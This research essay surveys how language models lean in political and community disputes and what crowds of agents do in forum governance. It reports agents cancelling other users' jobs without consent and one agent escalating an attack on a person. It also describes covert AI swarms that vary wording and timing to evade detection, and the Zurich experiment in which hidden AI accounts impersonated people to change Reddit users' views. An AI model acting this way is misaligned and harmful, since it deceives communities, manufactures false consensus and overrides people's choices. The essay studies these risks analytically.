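*MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) tested language models on 107 contentious issues from Encyclopaedia Britannica's ProCon website, ranging from gun control to whether golf is a sport. It presented each issue as a choice between two positions, in six neutral wordings, and ran each wording 15 times. Five models answered on every issue: Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two sizes of Llama 3.1. Four GPT and Grok models answered only on the ten issues that divided the first five most.

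All five models favoured the "pro" side, which supports whatever ProCon's question proposes, on more than half of the issues. The share ranged from 57.7 percent for Gemini to 78.8 percent for the smaller Llama. Gemini's figure is close enough to half to be chance, and ProCon's choice of questions may explain some of the lean in the other models. If the lean is real, an agent might tend to support proposed bans, new rules or new boards in volunteer communities, where people usually argue about whether to adopt a proposal.

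The models often agreed. On 26 issues, their shares of "pro" answers were all within ten percentage points of each other, and on 21 of those nearly every answer took the same side. For example, every model answered yes every time when asked whether AI is good for society. On 12 other issues, at least two models gave almost opposite answers. Claude Opus 4, for example, was the only one strongly opposed to school uniforms.

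Opus 4 also often refused to choose. It did so more than 30 percent of the time on 19 issues, and 83.3 percent of the time on gun control. The other models almost never refused.

Newer models take sides too. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine models, including GPT-5, about 24 issues, mostly concerning the Middle East, Asia and eastern Europe. The models nearly always chose a side, and all nine chose the same one on issues such as the war in Ukraine and the 2017 blockade of Qatar. DeepSeek, a Chinese company's model, supported the Chinese government on all five questions about China, while most of the others opposed it. A community arguing about a model maker's product has some reason to check whether that company's model favors the company's side.

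Osman and colleagues' benchmark uses 4,600 posts that about 200 politicians in 23 countries had published on X, half of them from ruling parties and half from the opposition. Nine models answered five multiple-choice questions about each post, wrote a reply to it, and wrote a comment to go with a quote of it. The researchers discarded a case if the five answers did not mostly agree or if the methods gave contradictory results.

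The published results cover five countries. Most models favoured posts by American Democrats over posts by Republicans. GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the newest models, supported 4 percent of the posts from Russia's ruling party and opposed 17 percent. It supported 42 percent of the Russian opposition's posts and opposed 2 percent. But it showed no stable support or opposition on almost four fifths of the ruling party's posts, so even a clear lean towards one camp doesn't predict whether a model will support or oppose a particular post.

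Some models agreed with almost everybody. DictaLM, an Israeli model, did not stably oppose a single post, and EuroLLM supported all groups more often than it opposed them. On a forum, an agent running on such a model would probably endorse whichever post it was answering.

### How often a stance reverses

Alali and colleagues tried to change models' stances in four ways. They added a one-sentence argument for the other side, added an argument for each side, reversed the framing of the question, or translated the question into a language spoken where the issue arose. The table shows for how many combinations of model and issue the model changed sides. The table includes GPT-5 and Mistral 7B, a small model whose stance was the easiest to change.

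| Change to the prompt | Stances reversed | Share | GPT-5 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument for the other side | 45 of 216 | 21% | 3 of 24 | 14 of 24 |
| Arguments for both sides | 37 of 216 | 17% | 4 of 24 | 8 of 24 |
| Reversed framing | 27 of 216 | 13% | 2 of 24 | 8 of 24 |
| Another language | 30 of 126 | 24% | 3 of 18 | not tested |

Just over half of the 216 stances survived every change. The researchers also asked each direct question in three wordings, and in 42 of the 216 combinations, paraphrasing alone was enough to produce opposite answers. This count is not strictly comparable with the figures for arguments, which come from majority votes over three wordings. Still, some of the reversals that seem to be due to an argument are probably due to the new wording that came with it.

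The language of a question can change a model's stance, which matters for projects with members in many countries. GPT-4o-mini supported Greece in a dispute over Aegean islands when asked in Greek, and Turkey when asked in Turkish. An agent that reads a complaint in one language and the reply in another could treat one party unfairly without either noticing.

Triedman and Shmatikov's arguments were longer and came from real sources, and they sometimes had large effects. Without arguments, Claude 3.5 Haiku was evenly split on whether to take down historic statues. With arguments only for removal, it supported removal every time, and with arguments only against, it opposed removal 97.2 percent of the time. The larger Llama always criticised the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law, after reading only arguments against it, but did so just 6.7 percent of the time when it also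 read a single argument in favour.

They summarise these shifts in an "open-mindedness" score. Let p₀ be the share of "pro" answers without arguments and p the share with a particular mix of arguments. A mix counts only if it reverses the model's majority answer, and the score for an issue is:

100 × Σ w × |p − p₀| / 9

The weight w is 3 for a balanced mix, 2 for a mix of three arguments to one, and 1 for a one-sided mix. For example, if a three-to-one mix cuts the "pro" share from 0.67 to 0.14, it adds 2 × 0.53 = 1.06 to the sum. Average scores on the full set ran from 5.19 to 7.14 out of 100. They look low because a model can get a high score only if balanced arguments also reverse its stance.

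Of the five models, Opus 4 had the highest score but also refused most often. It stopped refusing when the prompt contained arguments, even balanced ones. Forum threads nearly always contain arguments, so an agent that declines to give its opinion when a community tests it in an empty chat might still take sides in a thread. Newer Claude models may behave differently.

The way arguments are presented to a model also affects its stance. Cisneros-Velarde (2026), in *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, wrote 30 contested questions about history, politics and religion, each with three to seven one-sentence arguments for the same side. When five models answered the questions directly, the arguments changed their answers to the side argued for on between 3 and 53 percent of the questions, depending on the model and the format. Adding more arguments did not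 reliably increase the effect. Arguments taken from a different question had much less effect, so the models were responding to the content and not just to pressure.

One prompt format listed the arguments in a paragraph, and another told the model that it had already agreed with each of them. The second format was more effective overall on questions that asked whether the model agreed or disagreed. With it, gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, went from agreeing on 3 percent of the questions to 57 percent.

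A model can also contradict itself from one task to another. Osman and colleagues tested Google's Gemma 3 12B on 2,000 posts. Its multiple-choice answers showed a clear stance on 1,460 of them, but the reply and the quoting comment it wrote both matched that stance on only 714 of those. Many of the mismatches were mild. Two people who examined 30 of them often found hedged agreement, a complaint about missing context, or a reply to a side issue. An agent that votes for a proposal and then posts a lukewarm comment about it may look dishonest to other members, even though the two tasks just produced different answers.

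### When the question creates the lean

Some of these measured stances may come from the prompts. Researchers who need thousands of prompts often write templates such as "What is your opinion on X?" and fill in X for each issue. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, 2026) compared such templates with prompts that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote to imitate real ones from chat logs. Each method supplied 450 prompts on each of six topics, divided equally among requests for information, opinions and help with writing. A third of the prompts were even-handed, and the rest favoured one side or the other.

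Chalkidis gave both the template prompts and the realistic prompts to GPT-5.4 mini and Grok 4.3, and three other models rated the responses on a scale from −2 to 2, with 0 as neutral. On climate change, negative scores mean a lean towards urgent action. GPT-5.4 mini's responses to even-handed requests for information on that topic scored −1.63 with templates and −0.39 with realistic prompts. Across all 18 combinations of topic and task, the model's average distance from neutral was 0.48 with templates and 0.07 with realistic prompts.

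The inserted phrases caused much of this. A prompt about "the climate change and the appropriate policy response" implies that a response is necessary, and one about "the Russian invasion and action in Ukraine" sounds critical of Russia. These two topics accounted for 85 percent of the difference between the methods, so templates mislead more on some topics than on others. Models may also answer differently when they recognise a test, and three models that ranked the prompts by realism distinguished the templates from the other prompts more clearly than three people did. Chalkidis did not check whether recognising the templates changed the models' answers.

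The result weakens any claim, based only on templates, that a model has a strong lean of its own. It also suggests that the newest models can be close to neutral when people ask ordinary, open questions. Developers may be training them to be neutral. In Osman and colleagues' study, Gemma gave neutral answers 3.1 percent of the time before the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and 22.1 percent afterward. But Chalkidis tested only two models, and an average near zero can also result from one-sided answers that cancel each other out.

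Researchers can remove loaded phrases that would distort a test, but people in a real dispute will keep using them. A moderator on the synthesizer forum is more likely to ask the agent what to do about Petra's rudeness than to ask for "an overview of the discussion about Petra". One of her friends will ask how to stop the campaign against her.

Users can move a model further in one direction than the other. GPT-5.4 mini's responses moved 0.78 points towards more immigration when realistic requests for information presupposed the case for it, but stayed near neutral when the requests presupposed the case for less. When users wanted writing that supported more immigration, the model scored 1.82 out of 2 for supporting it, but it scored only 0.85 when they wanted support for less. So if two camps use the same model to argue for them, one camp's agent may argue much more firmly than the other's.

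### From national politics to community disputes

A short search found no published test of which side models take in disputes over codes of conduct, community diversity policies or leadership. The closest is Alipour and colleagues' test, which measured models' agreement with Reddit moderators' decisions. In disputed cases, the odds that Llama 70B agreed with a human moderator were about 15 percent lower when the moderator had approved a comment than when the moderator had removed it, which hints at a slight preference for removal.

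Models also differ in what they treat as breaking a rule. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) compares models that can read text and images. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 usually reached the same decision, but Gemma often labelled posts rude that Qwen labelled safe. In an argument about whether Petra is rude, the operator's choice of model could therefore determine which side the agent supports. Giving the agent the forum's rules would not necessarily fix this. Neumann and Turk (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, argue that rules in a prompt cannot completely govern what a model does.

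Models' sensitivity to wording and arguments very probably carries over from national politics to community disputes, where it may be even greater. A model's training data includes a vast amount of writing about gun control but nothing about whether Petra should stay, so the posts it reads will probably influence its stance more.

The direction of a model's lean is harder to generalize to community disputes. The nearest evidence on diversity policy is a summary of the positions that GPT-5.6 Luna took on politicians' posts. It opposed "anti-DEI rhetoric" (diversity, equity and inclusion) on American posts and supported "gender equality and meritocracy" on Israeli ones. Each camp in the dispute among Apache's contributors could have claimed one of these positions. A model's reaction to a national slogan is weak evidence of whether it would support a particular mentoring scheme or a quota for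 a project's board.

Models also know little about what a particular community values. *VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 75,000 comments from 15 subreddits, half from the top 5 percent of their community by votes and half from the bottom 70 percent. It scored models on how well they told the two groups apart, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The best model working only from a prompt scored 0.62, while much smaller models trained on a community's own comments reached 0.74.

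With basic prompts, the models missed more than 80 percent of the comments that communities had valued, including inside jokes and accounts of personal experience. They did best on political subreddits, which is another reason to doubt that good results on politics will hold for a forum about synthesizers. The comments were from 2016 and 2017, and the models included GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini, so newer models may do better. Still, an agent that applies general standards of courtesy could easily overlook that many members like Petra's bluntness.

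Disputes about AI are an exception, because researchers have tested models on that subject directly. *BiasLab* (2026), which tests models by framing workplace questions in two opposing ways, reports that models uniformly preferred AI-assisted hiring. It warns organisations not to rely on a model's own assessment when deciding whether to adopt AI. Trabelsi and colleagues asked 11 models for lists of five recommendations on investments, studies, careers and start-ups. AI appeared in 75 percent of the lists and usually came first, though there is no known correct rate to compare this with.

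Chalkidis found a much weaker lean. GPT-5.4 mini was almost exactly neutral on whether to adopt AI widely when the user was even-handed, and it moved towards the user's side when the user favoured one. The studies used different models, but the difference in tasks may matter more. Models tend to pick AI when they have to choose one option, but they can present both sides when they have several paragraphs to answer in. An agent in GHC's debate might therefore have written a fair summary of the draft policy and then cast a predictable vote on it.

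### Taking a side by naming things

An agent can favour a side without expressing any opinion. Since 2020, contributors to many software projects have argued about whether to replace terms such as "master", "slave" and "whitelist" with alternatives such as "main" and "allowlist". Supporters say the old terms put people off, and opponents tend to see the changes as pointless work or political pressure. An agent writing new code in such a project has to use one term or the other.

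Tan, Rahman and Tan (2026), in *From Codebases to LLMs*, searched 461 code repositories from projects of the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source software and co-founded an initiative to replace these terms. In 62.7 percent of them, at least one name in the code still contained a term that the initiative recommends replacing immediately. In 169 older repositories, the density of flagged terms had fallen by about 47 percent since before 2020, with nearly all of that drop in 2020 and 2021.

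The researchers then tested whether models would restore the old terms. They took 18 functions whose names contained one of these terms, hid the term wherever it appeared, and asked DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 to guess the missing word from the surrounding code. The prompt did not mention inclusive language. Four of the functions contained "abort", which is the name of a standard command and has no real substitute, so they served only to check that the test worked.

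On the other 14 functions, the models guessed the old term first in 15 of 56 attempts and had it among their top three guesses in 38. When there was an obvious alternative, they often chose it. None of the four models guessed "whitelist" first for a function that checks whether a host is on an approved list, and "allowlist" was a common answer for functions of this kind. But all four guessed "slave" for a function that deals with a hardware standard that uses the word.

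The models had to recover a hidden word, so a model that answered "whitelist" may just have been good at guessing what the programmer wrote. The test also covered only 18 functions. It still shows that models have defaults in this dispute, which vary from one function to the next. An agent helps the losing side if it writes "allowlist" in a project that voted to keep "whitelist", or restores "whitelist" in a project that has dropped it.

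Often the community hasn't voted on which terms to use. Only three of the 461 repositories had an explicit commitment to the new terms. In the rest, an agent that changes names while fixing an unrelated bug could restart an argument that members had dropped, and it might change dozens of files before anyone noticed. The safest choice is usually the term the surrounding code already uses, although this favours the people who don't want a change.

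An agent makes similar choices of words when it summarises a debate, and a test that only asks for opinions will miss them.

### How a persona or a thread could pick the side

An operator can choose an agent's side with a single instruction about whom to impersonate. Motoki and colleagues, cited by Alali and colleagues, had ChatGPT answer political questions normally and then as a supporter of a party. Its normal answers had a correlation of 0.957 with its answers as a Democrat, where 1 is a perfect match, and −0.118 with its answers as a conservative.

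Operators' personas are usually less direct than that, but they could still have an effect. A persona file that calls for strong opinions makes it harder for an agent to give a balanced answer, much as having to choose between two options does for a model. A line such as "Don't stand down", from the matplotlib agent's persona file, might then keep the agent on whichever side it picked first. The agent's job could also matter, even if its operator never mentioned the dispute. An agent told to help the forum grow may see Petra mainly as someone who drives newcomers away, while one told to get technical questions answered may see her as the forum's best member.

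The first posts in a thread could have a similar influence. Suppose three of Petra's critics post first, and the agent then reads the thread and comments. It has seen only one side, as in the experiments with one-sided arguments. The next time it reads the thread, it also finds its own comment agreeing with the critics, which resembles the format that worked so well on gpt-oss-120b.

This effect may be easy to undo. In Triedman and Shmatikov's study, a single opposing argument changed many answers, so one good post from a friend of Petra's might change the agent's position. It is also unclear whether being first is an advantage in itself. Triedman and Shmatikov put their arguments in random order, and they cite earlier research in which larger models favoured evidence that came later. Early posts may matter mostly because they are all the agent has seen when it first speaks.

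### A test on a real dispute

GHC's argument about AI would be good material for measuring these effects. The messages are public and dated, and a model trained before July 2026 cannot have read them. The dispute also includes a clear choice about whether the policy should keep the sentence "We strongly prefer human-written code". Researchers could run the whole test offline, so no volunteer would have to read anything an agent writes.

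They would select six messages in favour of keeping the sentence and six in favour of dropping it, match them for length and remove the names. Each agent would then see one of four threads:

- only the six messages for keeping the sentence
- only the six for dropping it
- all twelve, with those for keeping it first
- all twelve, with those for dropping it first

Comparing the first two threads would show the effect of a one-sided opening. The last two contain the same messages, so any difference between them would be due to the order of the messages.

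Each agent would have one of four personas: none, a plain helper, an agent with strong opinions that doesn't back down, or an agent whose operator sells an AI coding tool. It would vote on the sentence, summarise the thread and draft new wording. The researchers would phrase each of these three tasks in ten ways, based on real requests, and run each version 20 times. That comes to 4 × 4 × 3 × 10 × 20 = 9,600 outputs per model.

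Developers from both camps would rate a sample of the outputs from −1 (favours dropping the sentence) to 1 (favours keeping it), without knowing which persona or thread had produced them. Using raters from both sides follows the same reasoning as balanced approval. A judge model could rate the remaining outputs if its ratings agreed well enough with the developers' ratings. The researchers should count refusals and offers to hand the matter to a human separately, since scoring them as 0 would make them look like balanced answers.

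For each task, let L(a, t) be the average rating for persona a and thread t. The main results would be:

- opening effect = average over personas of L(a, keep only) − L(a, drop only)
- order effect = average over personas of L(a, keep first) − L(a, drop first)
- persona effect = the highest persona average minus the lowest, over all four threads

For example, if the average rating after reading only one camp's messages were 0.5 for the first thread and −0.3 for the second, the opening effect would be 0.8 out of a possible 2. The researchers would compare each effect with the differences produced by paraphrasing the request alone, because an effect of 0.8 would mean little if paraphrasing moved the ratings just as much.

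They should also repeat the test on a dispute unrelated to AI, such as an argument over renaming a project's "master" branch, to separate an agent's general behaviour from a tendency to side with AI. Two disputes would still be a small sample. The test also doesn't let agents search the web, read private messages from their operators or return many times, as they can in a live thread.

The results could help communities choose their rules. If openings had a large effect on votes but hardly any on summaries, a project could reasonably let agents summarise a thread but not vote. If order had a large effect, a project could show an agent the same thread in several orders and compare the results. If personas had the largest effect, members would need to see an agent's persona file to judge what it wrote.

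## What changes when many agents join a dispute

A volunteer community could probably put up with one agent that leans slightly towards banning people. But forty such agents can write more than volunteers have time to read, make an unpopular position look popular, repeat a leaning they all get from the same model, and turn one rude comment into several.

None of these effects is well documented in a real governance dispute, because matplotlib and Wikipedia each dealt with a single agent. The evidence comes from experiments and from Moltbook, the social network for agents that both Rathbun and Tom used. Crowds of people have caused similar trouble in real disputes, which gives some idea of what crowds of agents might do.

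### A poll that forty agents reverse

Suppose the synthesizer forum holds a poll on Petra. Of the 30 members who vote, 18 want to give her a final warning and 12 want to ban her. Then 40 agents vote, and 28 of them favour the ban.

| | Final warning | Ban |
|---|---|---|
| 30 members | 18 | 12 |
| 40 agents | 12 | 28 |
| Total | 30 | 40 |

The ban now wins by 40 to 30, although no member has changed their mind. Even 16 agents with the same leaning would, on average, have reversed the result.

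Counting the agents might make sense if each had formed its opinion independently, since 40 independent opinions would be a good deal of evidence about what the forum should do. Let ρ be the correlation between any two agents' opinions, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. If each of n opinions has variance σ², their average has variance

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

The average of m independent opinions has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent opinions that carry as much information as the n correlated ones:

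m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 40 agents and a correlation ρ of 0.5, m is 40/20.5, or 1.95, so the 40 agents are equivalent to about two independent ones. Sending more agents would add almost nothing, because m cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 here.

A correlation of 0.5 is less extreme than it may sound. Two agents that each favour a ban in 70 percent of disputes would agree 79 percent of the time with this correlation, compared with 58 percent if they were independent.

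If the forum weighted the agents' votes this way, each would count for about a twentieth of a vote, and the final warning would win by 18.6 to 13.4. Members aren't fully independent either, since Petra's friends talk to each other. If the correlation among members' votes were 0.1, their 30 votes would count as about eight independent votes, and the warning would still win, by 5.2 to 4.4.

The 0.5 is invented, and the right figure for agents in a governance dispute is unknown. The formula also assumes that every pair of agents is equally correlated, but agents running on two different models would probably form two clusters. The formula measures only how much the average opinion would vary by chance. If a model is biased against blunt people, adding more copies of it will not remove the bias.

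A forum that gives agents no standing should leave all 40 out of the count, even if their opinions are independent. On Wikipedia, where the arguments are supposed to matter more than the count, 28 versions of one argument should have no more weight than one version.

### How alike the copies are

Different models often favour the same side of a political question, and copies of one model have even more in common. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) simulated 50 agents, all running on a GPT model, choosing between two roads. When the researchers added one sentence warning that others might follow a routing tip, the agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty. Their average travel time rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone.

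Two other model families showed the same tendency, though their agents did not all settle on one road, so the size of the effect depends on the model. In groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the agents' journeys averaged 80 minutes, compared with 44 for the people's. Something similar could happen on a forum. If a moderator warns everyone that outsiders may be trying to influence a poll, people will probably react in different ways, but forty copies of a model might all reach the same conclusion about which side the outsiders are on.

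Small differences in what the agents read can break this pattern. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents had to spread out their requests to complete up to eight jobs. Groups running on Sol, an OpenAI model, completed 6.00 jobs on average. The average fell to 5.12 when all nine agents were given the same number to read and rose to 7.25 when each was given a different number. Different numbers also helped Google's Gemini, but Anthropic's Haiku made the same choice under every condition.

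This is an easy and useful fix for a job queue, but in a poll it would make the agents look more independent without giving any of them new knowledge about Petra. An operator could use it to hide that all the votes came from one model.

Agents may also grow more alike by reading each other. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) analysed 7 million posts by 32,000 agents on Chirper.ai, a social network on which every user is an agent. Agents tended to follow others that already posted similar things, and the similarity between connected agents then grew about sixfold over a year. This also happened among 4,805 agents that started without a character description, so their initial instructions can't explain it. The posts are from April 2023 to May 2024, and today's models may behave differently. But even if a forum requires agents from several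 companies, their opinions could still converge after a few months in the same threads.

### Consensus that nobody reached

Forty accounts that agree will influence people only if their judgments look independent. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues call this appearance of independent agreement "synthetic consensus" in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (*Science*, 2025). They define a malicious swarm as a set of agents that keep lasting identities, pursue a shared goal while varying their tone and content, adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight and can work across several platforms. They argue that what peers seem to think changes people's opinions more than evidence does, so many apparently independent accounts can sway them.

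A swarm of agents differs from ordinary sock puppetry mainly in how much work the operator has to do. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) distinguishes swarms from sets of invented personas that people still largely direct. A friend of Petra's who writes for six accounts has to remember what each has said. A swarm could keep track by itself and change its approach when the moderators started asking questions. Older detection methods look for accounts that behave suspiciously alike, but agents can easily vary their wording and posting times.

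Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as conditional, with good reason. They cite Russia's 2016 influence operation on Twitter, in which one percent of users saw 70 percent of the content and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. A volunteer community may be easier to sway than a national electorate, because a few dozen accounts can be a majority in a thread. But regulars often know each other, so forty strangers who suddenly care about Petra would look odd to them.

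The best evidence that agents can pass as people and change minds comes from an experiment on Reddit users who didn't know they were being studied. In the subreddit r/ChangeMyView, which has almost 4 million users, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to replies that convince them. A team at the University of Zurich ran AI-powered accounts there from November 2024 to March 2025 and summarized the experiment in *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). The accounts commented on 1,061 posts. The team excluded posts that were later deleted, which left 478 for analysis.

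The team randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of reply. Generic replies used only the post, while personalised replies also used the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which a model had guessed from their posting history. Replies in the community's style came from a model the team had trained on past comments that had won deltas. A system wrote 16 candidate replies, had a model choose the best one and posted it after a delay, and a researcher checked every comment. The personalised replies won deltas 18 percent of the time, the generic ones 17 percent and those in the community's style 9 percent, compared with 3 percent for human comments. According to the summary, no user raised a concern that AI had written the comments.

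The comparison with people somewhat overstates the agents' advantage. Human commenters post jokes and half-formed thoughts, while each AI reply had been chosen over 15 others. More than half of the original posts also dropped out of the analysis. The gap is still large, and the generic replies did better than about 96 percent of the subreddit's most successful commenters. But people post in r/ChangeMyView because they are willing to hear the other side, which is seldom true of people fighting over a ban. The experiment also tested only single replies, so it can't show whether many agreeing agents are more persuasive than one good argument.

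The experiment itself started a dispute. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The researchers acknowledged breaking the subreddit's rule against AI-generated comments and apologised. They argued that the subject was important enough to justify this, and that telling users would have made the study impossible. The university said the risks were minimal and that it could not block publication, though it had formally warned the lead researcher. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, called it one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen.

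The moderators pointed out that they often helped researchers who asked beforehand. 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment* quotes Reddit's chief legal officer as saying that the company had banned all the accounts involved. The researchers decided not to publish their results. The Decoder reports a total of 1,783 comments over four months, a tiny number for a forum of that size. Yet Sara Gilbert, who studies online communities at Cornell, asked whether members would still trust that they were not talking to bots, and whether the subreddit could serve its purpose if they didn't. Hidden agents can therefore damage a community even if they never change the outcome of a dispute.

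Suspicion harms honest members too. Schroeder and colleagues warn that people may accuse real users of being bots in order to discredit them. They also accept that personal AI tools could help people who lack time or fluency take part, as long as those people disclose the tools and nobody impersonates anyone. A moderator who reads only the comments can't tell whether forty agents in a thread are one operator's swarm or are helping forty people like Yusuf, who writes English slowly.

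### More posts than anyone can read

Agents can overwhelm a discussion without deceiving anyone. If each of the 40 agents on Petra's forum replied once to each of the 30 members, they would add 1,200 comments. If each comment were 150 words long, a volunteer reading 240 words a minute would need twelve and a half hours to read them all.

The largest example of such discussion is on Moltbook, a site that works like Reddit. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, collected 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments by 184,909 active agents, from the site's launch in January 2026 to 6 October. As a thread got more comments, its chains of replies hardly got longer. Most comments answered the original post, and chains usually stopped after about three levels.

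Many of the comments had little to do with the posts they answered. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) studied 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the site's first 40 days. A model trained to recognise arguments classified 64.6 percent of the comments it examined as neither supporting, disputing nor rephrasing what they replied to. Half of the first comments arrived within 55 seconds, and 91.4 percent of authors whose posts received comments never commented in their own threads. An agent that behaved this way in a Wikipedia RfC would leave editors with a page of remarks to read and nobody to answer their questions.

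How much the agents posted depended heavily on their instructions. Moltbook's agents regularly download a checklist from the site and follow it. On 5 February, the check-in interval in their instructions changed from every few hours to every 30 minutes, and the share of posts that received any comment fell from 90.1 to 32.0 percent. The researchers attribute the drop to posts multiplying faster than comments. But agents also flooded the site with posts for a token-trading scheme a few days later, so the new schedule may not explain the whole drop.

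*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) counted 356,389 of these trading posts on 9 February alone, 96 percent of everything posted that day. It also found 886 posts by other agents discussing the flood in communities unrelated to trading, and about a third of these were complaints. The complaints seem to have achieved little, but when Moltbook capped what new agents could do, their average number of actions on the first day fell by 88 percent. Some volunteer communities have also begun to limit agents' accounts.

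A few accounts can flood a site with comments. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, examined 447,043 comments from Moltbook's first weeks and found that four accounts had written 32 percent of them. After the site intervened, those accounts' share of activity fell to 0.5 percent. Moderators of a volunteer forum could stop a similar flood by blocking four accounts, but they would find it much harder to deal with the same number of comments from thousands of agents that each posted once or twice.

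Pointless comments would probably harm people more than they harmed Moltbook's agents, because an agent loses nothing by reading them but a volunteer may give up on the thread. The members who remain would be those with the most free time or the strongest feelings, and their views could differ from everyone else's. This is a reasonable prediction from what maintainers say about reviewing machine-written code, but researchers have not yet measured it in a dispute over moderation or leadership.

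### Hostile openings

Feng and colleagues also tested whether hostility spreads among agents. Their data cover about 148,000 agents, a million posts and 3.2 million comments from Moltbook's first month. A language model labelled a post or comment as hostile if it attacked another agent, but not if it was merely negative. On hostile posts, 13.7 percent of comments were also hostile, compared with 3.6 percent on other posts. When an early comment was hostile, 25.9 percent of later comments were hostile, compared with 11.1 percent otherwise.

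Based on the figures for posts, a thread with 40 comments would have about five hostile comments after a hostile opening and one or two after a civil one. The topic may explain part of the difference, since a topic that provokes a hostile post will tend to provoke hostile comments too. The researchers checked the labelling model's reliability on a different task, recognising a community's norms, so its judgment of hostility is less certain.

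Agents on Moltbook still attacked each other less in comments than people on Reddit did. Most hostile comments received no reply, and most of the replies were neutral. Feng and colleagues interpret this as agents withdrawing rather than escalating. But the silence may only reflect how rarely agents replied to comments of any kind. Only 0.5 percent of conversations reached a reply to a reply. Rathbun's attack on Shambaugh shows that an agent can escalate when it has a grievance and instructions to stand its ground.

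Zerhoudi and colleagues found even less conflict, classifying only 0.01 percent of the relations between messages as disagreement. The two studies measured different things, since a comment can be an insult without containing a counterargument, and vice versa. But it would be strange for agents to insult each other hundreds of times more often than they disagreed, so at least one of the methods probably misclassifies many comments.

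On Chirper.ai, 31 percent of agents posted something toxic at least once, according to an automated score. Most of the toxic posts came from a large number of moderately toxic agents, so banning the worst few would not have prevented most of them. Hashemi and Macy reduced harmful activity by up to 42 percent with a prompt that told agents to consider the harm a post might do before publishing it. The agents' operators can add such a prompt, but the moderators of a forum where the agents post cannot.

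### Who was running the accounts

All the findings from Moltbook depend on its agents having acted on their own, and many may not have. Li tried to separate autonomous accounts from human-influenced ones by the timing of their posts. Agents built on OpenClaw run on a schedule, so an agent left alone should post at regular intervals, while one prompted by a person should post irregularly. Li scored each account by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by the average gap. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li classed the 15.3 percent that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8 percent that scored above 1 as human-influenced. The rest fell in between. Shambaugh appears to have cited this estimate when he considered whether a person had posed as Rathbun, although it gives shares of accounts rather than of activity.

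But irregular timing is weak evidence that a human is involved. The site changed how often agents checked in during Li's 14 days of data, so an agent that followed its instructions perfectly could look irregular. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 99 of the 100 busiest long-lasting agents had irregular timing, although most of them acted at intervals far too short for a person. Li has stronger evidence from a 44-hour shutdown, after which accounts with irregular timing returned first. Operators had to log their agents in again by hand, so those paying attention would have done it soonest.

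It is also unclear how many people were involved. De Marzo and colleagues cite an investigation by the security company Wiz that found about 17,000 people controlled Moltbook's 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. But Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the 106,916 X accounts that owners had linked to their agents and found that 99.99 percent were linked to only one agent. The most likely explanation is that some people used many X accounts. Of the linked accounts, 71 percent had no biography and a default picture.

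Not knowing who controls each agent is most harmful to a volunteer community when it counts opinions. If each agent has to name an owner and the owners are empty accounts, a moderator could count 88 participants where there is only one. Research on how agents behave is also affected, but less. A person who prompted an agent to pick a fight could have started some of the hostile threads, but the rest of the thread would still show how other agents reacted.

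### When every member sends an agent

Forty agents could also all be honest. Suppose every member of the forum sends one agent, and each agent is loyal and discloses whom it represents. Each would be doing what advocates of personal agents recommend. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested whether groups like this reach good results by comparing teams in which each user had an agent with a single agent that served everybody, across 77 scenarios and up to five models.

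In one set of scenarios, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs, and the score was the value of the completed work. A single Claude Opus 5 agent achieved 64 percent of the best possible score. When each researcher had an Opus 5 agent, the team achieved 30 percent if the agents could message each other and 7 percent if they couldn't. Teams also did worse than a single agent at scheduling urgent patients, arranging group orders and merging code before a deadline.

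The agents often failed by doing too little. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66 to 10 percent. The opposite happened on Moltbook, where agents had a checklist with instructions to keep participating. A crowd of agents may therefore flood a discussion or leave the work to each other, depending on what their operators tell them.

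Agents running on GPT and Qwen models instead interfered with others, cancelling or cutting back other users' jobs without their consent about four to seven times per run. Opus 5 agents never did this. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so these agents may have been making sensible choices about the budget. In a governance dispute, an agent that closed another member's proposal because it seemed less valuable would give people a new reason to be angry, even if the agent's judgment was sound.

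Adding a lead agent with no jobs of its own improved the teams at every size. When the lead was also told to rank the jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the single agent. These results suggest that it is better to have one agent organise a discussion than to have thirty negotiate it. But a shared budget has a best allocation once everyone has stated how much each job matters, and there is no comparable way to settle whether Petra should stay. A lead agent could collect objections and keep a list of open questions, but it should let members rank the options.

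### Crowds of people in real disputes

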